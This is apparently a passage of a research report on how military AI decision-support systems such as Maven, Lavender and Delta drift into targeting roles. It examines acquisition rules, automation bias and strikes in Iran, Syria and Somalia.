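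NATO allies agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without a competition, according to *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025). An official at NATO's military headquarters told Rozouvan that nine member countries already used Maven. That may justify the haste, but a system that works for nine countries separately still has to handle secrets that 32 allies share on different terms.

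NATO began using MSS before testing it much. It expected its staff to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest exercises, staff first tried MSS in an exercise in May, but the director of the task force that runs the system said a later exercise would be its first real test. In March 2026 the deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, which was about to receive MSS, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

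Three months later, NATO's security board cleared MSS for the alliance's classified network. The task force's director said the clearance gave "full authorization" to use it for everything, including missions, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO has also begun using MSS for desk work, such as scripting exercises and generating the imaginary enemy's responses.

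If a country gives NATO an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps it out of the targeting workflows. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, described this barrier between intelligence and targeting in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The tag is stronger than a written rule because nobody has to remember the restriction. But someone has to apply the tag, and an officer who has seen the image elsewhere in MSS still knows what it shows.

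Lubecke also wants machines to pass data directly to one another in future, with people involved only "when they have to". Tags would then matter more, since fewer people would be there to notice a mistake.

Some allies would prefer another supplier. In 2026 the Dutch parliament called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France tested its own command system, Arcadia, according to AFCEA, which publishes SIGNAL magazine. The French army's deputy chief of staff asked whether to adopt Maven "blindly" or look elsewhere. The dispute is mostly about depending on an American company, and a European platform could do the same targeting work.

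### China's small orders

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its requests for bids on AI projects. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024 and closely examined many of those that concern command, intelligence and targeting. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon.

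Some requests were for software resembling an ordinary news service, which would collect news, social media and business data, display major events on a map and predict unrest or political tension. One such system would also help commanders plan their response. Other requests were openly for combat, such as tools to identify submarines from sonar, control more than 80 aircraft at once, help missiles distinguish a target from its surroundings, or assess the damage after a strike. The PLA hopes that decision-support software will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. But officers who are weak at making decisions may also be poor at spotting the software's mistakes.

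Requests don't always make clear whether a tool is for surveillance or for attack. The Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, such as finding a satellite in an image without any plan to destroy it. Probasco and colleagues used clues such as the quality of data required, since guiding a weapon usually takes better data than watching something. Even a correct classification describes only what the buyer wanted at the time. The army could later use a ship-tracking tool it bought for surveillance to aim missiles, without issuing a new request.

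*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a companion study from CSET, the same Georgetown University centre, covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded over the same two years. The winners included 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one contract. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA were still the leading contractors. When a military buys image recognition, data fusion and tracking from different firms, it may not be clear from any single contract that it is buying a targeting system.

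The PLA is also adapting general-purpose language models. It requested a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

All of this is evidence only of demand, since a request may lead to a failed prototype or to nothing. The sample also excludes classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems. Outsiders can't easily check the analysis, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents as too sensitive.

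### How the cases compare

| System | Original purpose | Added function | Who approved the change | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Suggest sites for analysts to study | Rapid production of targets, including homes | Unknown | IDF statements, anonymous intelligence sources |
| Lavender | Organise data on suspected militants | Names accepted as targets after a brief check (the IDF denies this) | "The army", according to officers | Six anonymous officers, IDF statements |
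| Where's Daddy? | Locate people on a list | Timing of attacks on homes | Unknown | Anonymous officers |
| Kropyva | Plan and calculate artillery fire | Data from Griselda | Unknown | Press reports, a minister's post |
| Delta | Battlefield management and planning | Choosing where and how to attack | Government adopted Delta; no separate decision on this use is known | Official announcements, press reports |
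| NATO's MSS | Intelligence, targeting and planning | Scripting exercises | NATO allies approved the purchase | NATO announcements, interviews |
| Chinese tools | Varied, from news analysis to missile guidance | Unknown | Unknown | Requests and contract awards, little on use |

Delta comes closest to function creep, but the term fits only loosely because attacking enemy positions is an obvious reason to map them. Lavender may not qualify at all. If the IDF is right, its use never changed in the way the officers described. Even if the officers are right, someone approved the new use after considering the results of a test, though the order, its exact date and the name of whoever gave it are not public.

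## Is this drift or design, and what drives it?

Outsiders rarely know who approved a support tool's new role in targeting, and there are two possible explanations. According to the drift thesis, nobody approved the role as a whole, because the software's influence grew through small steps that each made sense to the people taking them. According to the design thesis, commanders wanted targeting tools from the start, and the word "support" was convenient because a weapon would have attracted more scrutiny.

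Whether the change is drift or design affects what a remedy could achieve. If tools drift into new uses, a rule that makes an official compare a tool's current use with its original purpose might change the outcome, since that official may never have seen the whole change before. If commanders planned the change, the same official would probably approve it.

### What would separate the two

The design thesis is that officials intended the tool to be used for targeting and labeled it support to avoid a review. A plan or speech that names the targeting use before it existed would be evidence of the intention. For the label, there would need to be some sign that officials considered treating the tool as a weapon and decided against it for that reason. If the change was drift, one would expect to find functions that users or engineers suggested along the way, and no record of anyone reviewing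 the accumulated change.

Later approval is weak evidence of either drift or design. An official who endorses a tool that troops already use in a war may have wanted it all along, or may feel unable to take it away.

### Testing both on the cases

For Maven, the evidence of design is stronger than the official story suggests. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, interviewed people who built the Maven Smart System (MSS) and found that Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, had earlier written two draft operating concepts about connecting intelligence with operations. When the project began in 2017, the Army assigned it to a military intelligence brigade, which suited software that helps analysts. Cukor wanted something other than a tool for analysts, and he found allies in an artillery officer, Joe O'Callaghan, and in General Michael Kurilla of the 18th Airborne Corps.

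Cukor also said early on that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The US military often calls an entire armed drone, including its camera, a weapon system, so the remark is less incriminating than it sounds.

The system's function had changed by the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in which an AI program scanned satellite images, suggested an old tank as a target and asked soldiers to confirm it. Once they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This was apparently the corps's first experiment with MSS, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says did not go especially well. Still, the test connected target detection to a weapon almost four years before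 the production contract. That same year, Kurilla told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

A few officers probably intended to connect the analysts' software to the guns, but the Army's choice of an intelligence brigade suggests that the wider institution saw the project differently at first. Probasco credits the project's success to leaders who were willing to change direction, which doesn't fit a fixed plan. Breaking Defense likewise reported that the team was taking technology it had developed to track terrorists and applying it to possible wars with advanced states.

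The claim that officials called Maven "support" to escape a weapons review is much weaker, because no public document seems to show this. The corps ran live-fire exercises, invited officers from NATO countries and published a screenshot in a newsletter, so it probably wasn't trying to hide a targeting tool. The label may still have been convenient, but that isn't evidence that officials chose it for that reason.

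The other cases include both drift and design. Ukraine's Delta looks like drift. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) traces it to a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 and says it grew "application by application" as soldiers asked for more. Thunderforge is clearly design, because it was for war planning from the start. If the intelligence officers are right, Lavender was also a deliberate choice, though a hasty one, because Israel's army first decided to attack junior militants in their homes and then turned to software that could supply enough names. Advana fits the drift thesis best, because its data checks still covered only the financial accounts as its uses spread to munitions.

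### Why a new use costs so little

Some features of modern software make it easy to add new uses, whatever anyone intended. Suppose a headquarters runs ten programs and wants each to exchange data with every other. Connecting them in pairs takes 45 links, and adding an eleventh program takes ten more. If every program connects to one shared data layer instead, the first ten need only ten links and the eleventh needs one. Somebody has to argue for the budget to build ten more links, but a single link may take only an engineer's time, so a shared layer removes an occasion for asking whether the connection is a good idea.

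In October 2021 other services and commands joined an exercise and plugged their own software and hardware into MSS, and US Space Force operations followed in 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two areas that lack a shared platform like this, ammunition resupply and air mission planning, where they think AI could save as much labour as it did in targeting. The main obstacle there is getting access to the data rather than writing the software. Much of the data sits in individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, where no other program can read it.

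Removing manual hand-offs has a similar effect. When staff carried information between sections by hand, it was easy to see that a tool used only within the intelligence section was an intelligence tool. In MSS, adding the next step extends the software into another section's work without anyone having to carry information there, so the change is harder to notice.

Speeding up one step also creates a case for automating the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the 18th Airborne Corps can now fire so quickly that its artillery will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They make a related argument about aircraft missions, which still take 72 hours to plan. This process can continue without a grand plan, because each success exposes the slowest remaining step.

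The way Kurilla measured progress also encouraged drift. He judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they had finished a planned set of features. This is a sensible way to avoid useless software, but it meant that anything that sped up targeting counted as progress, whether or not it was part of the original idea.

### From milestones to updates

A traditional US weapons programme needs approval at fixed points before it can continue. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.02* (2015), the military first set out what the weapon had to do. A senior official then decided at Milestone A whether to mature the technology, at Milestone B whether to begin full development, and at Milestone C whether to produce the weapon. Lawyers and safety engineers had a fairly stable design to examine and obvious deadlines for doing so.

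A prototype agreement is much looser. The usual form is an "other transaction", which is exempt from most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon pays a company to build a prototype. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype works, it can move to production without another competition. Maven's early work used a broad agency announcement, a different but similarly flexible arrangement that let O'Callaghan set goals instead of firm requirements. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. The contractor that managed the work added and dropped suppliers, and at least 21 companies took part.

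The software acquisition pathway, which dates from 2020, makes this flexibility a standard process. The Pentagon made the pathway mandatory for software development in 2025, as JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* explains. Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), an official checks five documents after a planning phase: a statement of needs, an agreement with the users, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The programme can then begin the execution phase, in which it must deliver new capabilities at least once a year. The pathway exempts programmes from the old joint requirements process, and the Pentagon does not treat them as major programmes however much they cost.

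| | Traditional weapons programme | Prototype agreement | Software pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Detailed requirements, approved early | A problem or goal | Short statement of needs, revised over time |
| Main decisions | Milestones A, B and C | Award, then possible production | Start of execution, then yearly or faster releases |
| Legal review, if the product is a weapon | Before fielding | Before fielding | Before fielding |
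| How a new function may arrive | A formal modification | A change to the prototype | An ordinary release |

Buying a weapon quickly does not remove the legal duty to review it. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers off-the-shelf and rapid purchases, but only of weapons and weapon systems. Two military lawyers add in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use, the earlier legal opinion no longer holds. Software that nobody has called a weapon never had such an opinion. Fast purchasing matters mostly because it removes the dates on which somebody would have had to ask what the software had become.

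How the military buys software doesn't help answer that question either. The software pathway is open to "any combat, combat support or business system program", according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, so a payroll system and a targeting system can go through the same process.

The pathway does include some chances to notice a change. The acquisition strategy must explain how the programme will obey the law, and the sponsor should revisit the statement of needs about once a year. But in the yearly value assessment, users judge whether the improvements are timely and worth the money, and an officer who has just received a quicker way to order strikes will presumably say they are. The data that programmes send to the Pentagon twice a year "will not be used for program oversight". The pathway specifically requires the test strategy to include a safety-critical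 risk assessment only when software is embedded in weapons or other military hardware. That requirement would not cover a targeting program that runs on cloud computers, though general safety standards would still apply.

The old process had serious flaws. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB SWAP Supporting Documents* (2019) called the Pentagon's approach to software broken and warned that delays put troops at unacceptable risk by keeping useful tools from them. A tool that spends years in procurement can also produce wrong results because the battlefield has changed in the meantime.

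### When is an update a new tool?

The 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. If the cycles ran without a break from August 2020 to the production contract of May 2024, the corps completed about 15. During one, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Continuous updating is meant for fixes like this, but the same kind of release could also introduce a recommendation of which aircraft should attack.

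*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests how well the Pentagon's acquisition rules handle AI. It takes two hypothetical programs through the planning phase of the software pathway, one that recommends targets and one that plans fuel-efficient flights. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting AI, they gave explicit direction on testing but only partial direction on data, traceability, upkeep and human oversight.

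Two of the gaps bear directly on drift. The rules set no clear trigger for reauthorising a changed model, so staff may treat a material change as an ordinary update. They also set no fixed gate for confirming, before execution starts, that human oversight will work. Only one of the two researchers did the scoring. No real programme was involved, so this is evidence about the rules, not about what programme offices do; a careful office could add its own triggers.

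Licences make the boundary even harder to see. Lugo and Davis note that the military increasingly gets generative AI through licences and platform contracts, including large awards to Palantir. When a supplier adds a function, the military may receive it under a licence it has already paid for. The Pentagon can also buy more of a product by raising the contract's ceiling, as it did for MSS, without having to write a new contract that describes what the product now does.

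No public audit or study seems to have followed a military AI tool after purchase and recorded each change in its function. The Inspector General's audit of Advana came closest, but it examined data controls and did not trace how Advana's uses had grown. Lugo and Davis recommend comparing the rules with real programmes and contracts, which would start to fill this gap.

### The September 2026 instruction

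The Pentagon's newest software policy speeds up this way of working. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, describes software as "never done" and tells staff to treat testing and compliance checks as continuous, "not final gates". It makes the software pathway the preferred process for all software acquisition, with other transactions among the default ways to solicit bids. It also makes reuse the default. Staff should treat code, data structures and algorithms as property of the whole department rather than of one programme, which comes close to officially endorsing the shared layer.

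The instruction also keeps developers accountable for code that AI writes, and requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly. For each AI-enabled capability, the military must work out the risks of the particular use, set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards.

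That last requirement could catch some drift. If a unit starts using an image-sorting tool to nominate targets, the risks of the particular use have changed. But the instruction doesn't specify who must notice, or when a use becomes new. Its glossary doesn't define "safety-critical" either, so a developer might be unsure whether a change in the ranking of proposed strikes counts. Its references include dozens of policies on software, security and privacy, but not Directive 3000.09 or the directive on the law of war. Those directives apply anyway, but a software team that works from the instruction alone would have little reason to look them up.

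If AI-written code lets a team produce three times as many changes with the same number of reviewers, each change gets a third of the attention, unless the team spends less time on some changes so it can review others more closely. The instruction allows for this by tying the depth of human review to risk, which makes it more important to know which changes are risky.

### Why it is hard to go back

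Once a headquarters relies on a tool, it becomes hard to remove. When oversight moves to a new office, that office may accept the tool's current functions as the starting point rather than review them afresh. When MSS moved from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to new offices in 2026, DefenseScoop asked how the handover differed from an earlier one. The agency referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operations security. So it isn't clear whether anyone compared the platform with its original purpose. Part of the handover concerned who authorises the system, a decision that rests mainly on whether it is secure enough to run on military networks.

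Staff cuts could make a tool indispensable, because people who no longer do a job by hand forget how. This is plausible but poorly documented. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 does not show that any headquarters abolished 1,980 posts. The evidence of dependence on suppliers is stronger. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, even after calling its maker a security risk. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making MSS the central platform for command and control would lock the military in "for a decade".

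Speed is the strongest motive, and commanders state it openly. Army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per target. Nobody could gather intelligence by hand at that pace, so the goal more or less requires software to do it.

An opponent's adaptations add to the same pressure. The lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the targeting software stops recognising them. Its users would want a fix within hours, but the Army's central legal review takes longer. The lawyers want to speed up reviews without reducing their number, but someone under fire may see little difference between a slow review and a refusal. CSIS makes the competitive argument bluntly: "Indefinite caution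 is not a neutral posture."

This pressure fits both theses, because it gives commanders a reason to plan targeting tools and everyone else a reason to accept the next small step without waiting for a full review. It explains less about slow or fixed targets, such as a bridge, because a headquarters usually has time to check them.

### Tools that stayed put

Some tools have not moved toward the use of force, and others have been set aside. PANDA, the Air Force's maintenance software, was also intended for planning missions but apparently has not been used for it. The tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose for ammunition and air missions do not exist yet, mostly because the data they need is scattered. Russia has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old command system that it built from the top down, according to CSIS, and its troops prefer simpler tools that grew out of their own needs.

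These examples suggest that a tool needs connected data and people who find it useful, not just a senior officer who wants it. The small steps described in the drift thesis tend to provide both. Many more such examples probably go unreported, because journalists and auditors have little reason to write about a parts-forecasting tool that is only ever used for maintenance. The published cases therefore make the path from support to targeting look more common than it is.

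No official stopped any of these tools after deciding that its influence on the use of force had grown too much. NATO's tags keep some images out of targeting, but they restrict the data, not the platform. The closest case was the refusal by Google's employees in 2018, which changed Maven's supplier but did not stop the project.

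## When a person approves every strike, how much has the software decided?

American and Israeli officials answer most worries about targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike. That may well be true, but it shows little about what the person contributed. An officer may have studied a site for months and use the software only to save typing, or may see the site for the first time on the screen and approve it within a minute.

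The counterfactual test would separate these two officers. If the software had produced a different output and everything else had stayed the same, the first officer's decision would probably not have changed, and the second's probably would have. Outsiders can't run this test on a real strike, but they can study how people treat a machine's advice, work out how much checking is possible in the time available, and examine the few strikes that officials have talked about.

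### Why people accept the machine's answer

Even a careful analyst can develop automation bias. An analyst who has seen a program give the right answer two hundred times has good reason to expect another, and checking takes time away from other work. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be a particular problem when people work fast and a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. An analyst who sees only "rocket launcher, high confidence" can't tell whether the weak step was the image, the location or the intercepted call that supposedly matched them.

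In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects this bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and participants could change their first answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

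If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new targeting tool could make them worse at spotting its mistakes, by moving them from no knowledge to a little. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified a plane. Officers have more training, but they may be exhausted or have a superior waiting for an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that over-trust varies with the user than it is of how often a targeting officer would accept a bad recommendation.

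### Options that never reach the screen

Software can also influence a decision by determining which options a person sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this with an imagined strike. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list that gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for plans that use only aircraft already in the area. The system offers one plan, warns that the bomb it uses has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the risk that the target will escape.

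The system behaves well in this example, and better than many real ones might. Even so, the three officers are now comparing a large bomb with no strike. They could also follow the target until it leaves the built-up area, or wait an hour for an aircraft with a smaller bomb, but the screen doesn't show these options, so somebody has to think of them. The analyst helped narrow the choice by asking for that filter, and a lawyer who joins the discussion later may not know it was applied.

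### Ninety real targets and 495 false ones

Suppose a computer-vision model examines 10,000 objects in drone and satellite images, and 100 of them are military. The model detects 90 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong. As with the maintenance forecasts, most alerts are false because the model is built to detect something rare.

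The result then depends heavily on the people who review the alerts. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that they keep all 90 real targets.

| False alerts that reviewers reject | False alerts left | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 248 | 73% |
| 90% | 50 | 35% |
| 99% | 5 | 5% |

Reviewers who catch nine false alerts out of ten may feel they are doing a thorough job, yet a third of the objects they approve are not military. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the false alerts to about five, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. A second reviewer who looks at the same blurred image and can see that a colleague has approved it will catch far fewer. Neither reviewer will find the ten military objects that the model missed.

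The same model's alerts would be much more reliable on an army base. If half of the 10,000 objects there were military, it would produce 4,500 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so only about 5 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. An officer who learned to trust the model on bases could trust it far too much in a city, even though its error rates were the same in both places.

The figures in this example are invented, and real ones are scarce. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms, so it can't replace the invented ones. The models have probably improved since then, and a proper target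 file relies on more than one image.

### Five hundred hours of checking

If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets take 500 analyst-hours. Finishing in a day would take about 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many people. A cell of 20, the size the Army praised in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, could spend about 14 minutes on each target working the same shifts. At the 20 seconds a name that an Israeli officer reported for Lavender, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours.

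So a thousand targets a day doesn't by itself rule out a serious review. That review depends on how many people the commander assigns and how long they may take. Thirty minutes per target also allows for only one person's opinion. If an intelligence analyst, a specialist in civilian harm and a lawyer each need half an hour per target, the total rises to 1,500 hours of work a day.

The calculation overstates the rush in one respect, because armed forces vet many targets before a war begins. An air base or a radar station may have had a file for years. Spread over six months, 500 hours of checking is about four hours of work per weekday, and on the first day of the war the staff mostly need to confirm that nothing has changed. That check still takes 83 hours at five minutes a target. If they skip it, they may attack a site whose use has changed since it was vetted.

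### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before they had the platform. CSIS doesn't explain the basis for that comparison. The rate later fell. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and links Maven to almost all of them.

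Maven's contribution to each strike is much less clear. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says that humans selected all the targets.

All three accounts could be true. If the software sorted a list that analysts had vetted over several years, it mostly determined the order of attack. If it proposed new sites and staff accepted them within minutes, it had far more influence on what US forces destroyed. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the 1,000 targets fell into each group.

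Although files had been prepared in peacetime, staff apparently still did some of the work very late and in a rush. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation, which reported that the order for a large assault came in the last days of February and that staff then used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had once taken hours.

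### What investigators found at Minab

The places US forces hit that morning included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the attack came at around 10:45 local time and killed at least 175 people. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

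The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the only accounts of its findings come from officials who spoke to reporters. These officials largely agree that outdated intelligence was the main cause. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed that information to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, according to a New York Times report summarised by Gizmodo.

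The label had once been accurate, because the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances apparently cut it off from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note and the unconnected systems, according to The Decoder, though some of the same officials may have spoken to more than one newspaper.

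None of these mistakes required AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same, and noted that human reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. There seems to be no public evidence for the popular theory that a computer-vision model misclassified the school as a barracks.

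### What AI may have contributed

Six months later, the account officials gave Bloomberg was less favourable to the software. They listed overreliance on AI, stale intelligence and staff cuts among the failures that led to the strike. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the target files. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

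If both accounts are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias. The staff accepted output from Maven, but they also took the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, although Maven apparently wasn't built to give that warning.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the software presumably relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's old label and repeated a human error. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't show what the person knew about the site beyond what was on the screen.

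The result of the counterfactual test depends on which output we imagine changing. If Maven had left the site off its list, someone might have added it anyway, because the old label would still have been in the database. If Maven had ranked the site lower, US forces might have attacked it later in the war, by which time the school would probably have closed. If Maven had warned that the file was years out of date, an analyst would probably have looked at a recent image and seen the playground. So a different output could well have saved the children, even though the software probably didn't create the mistake.

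People might have caught it too. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*), and nobody from that team reviewed the site before the attack. The Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm work (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

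The team had been part of a wider programme, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) found that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure came from adding software and how much from removing people.

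Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies a military's existing failures. This fits Minab fairly well, because one wrong database entry is more dangerous when staff can turn a thousand entries into strikes within a day. But the argument is hard to test, since almost any mistake in a fast campaign could count as an old failure that AI made worse.

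The full report might show what Maven displayed about the school and who looked at it. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By late September the United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

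### The vehicle at Barisha

An earlier strike in Syria shows more clearly how one detection can lead to an attack. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends.

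Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat. The helicopters killed both of his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

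Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. According to the book, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which an accuracy test would have scored as a success. A human then wrongly judged the people in it to be a threat. But without the alert there would probably have been no strike, so the decision depended almost entirely on the software's output.

Software can help by noticing what people miss, but the example also suggests that these detections may be the hardest for people to check. During a raid, a commander has good reason to want to know about an approaching vehicle. But the observers had missed this one, so they had presumably not been following it and would have known little about where it came from.

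### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also looks for a pattern across many strikes. Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, at the same time as it was introduced in Iraq and Syria. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's integration lead calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

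Airwars compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The counts below cover alleged US strikes, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
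| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The apparent fall in precision could easily be chance. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. If four more of them had, the share would have matched the later figure of one in five. That difference is small in a war where witnesses are few and reports often conflict.

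The growth in strikes is a more plausible effect of Maven, whose purpose was to find more targets faster. But the growth seems to have begun before the software arrived. The War Horse, which also uses Airwars data, reports 19 strikes for 2016. If 64 took place in the two years to December 2017, about 45 were in 2017, more than double the previous year's number. The pace then rose to about 77 a year. The two publications may count strikes slightly differently, so these annual figures are rough.

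A change in the rules fits that timing better. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Thomas Waldhauser, then the general leading US forces in Africa, said the looser rules let the military attack targets more quickly, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Another source in the article said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". The administration also moved approval down the chain of command, and the military used more private contractors.

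The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. The minimums for just the four years around Maven's arrival add up to 104, so they probably include incidents with weaker evidence. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths. Other forces also carry out strikes in Somalia, and a commentary in Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria can lead it to attribute some of those strikes to the United States. A rise in other forces' strikes could then look like a rise in American strikes.

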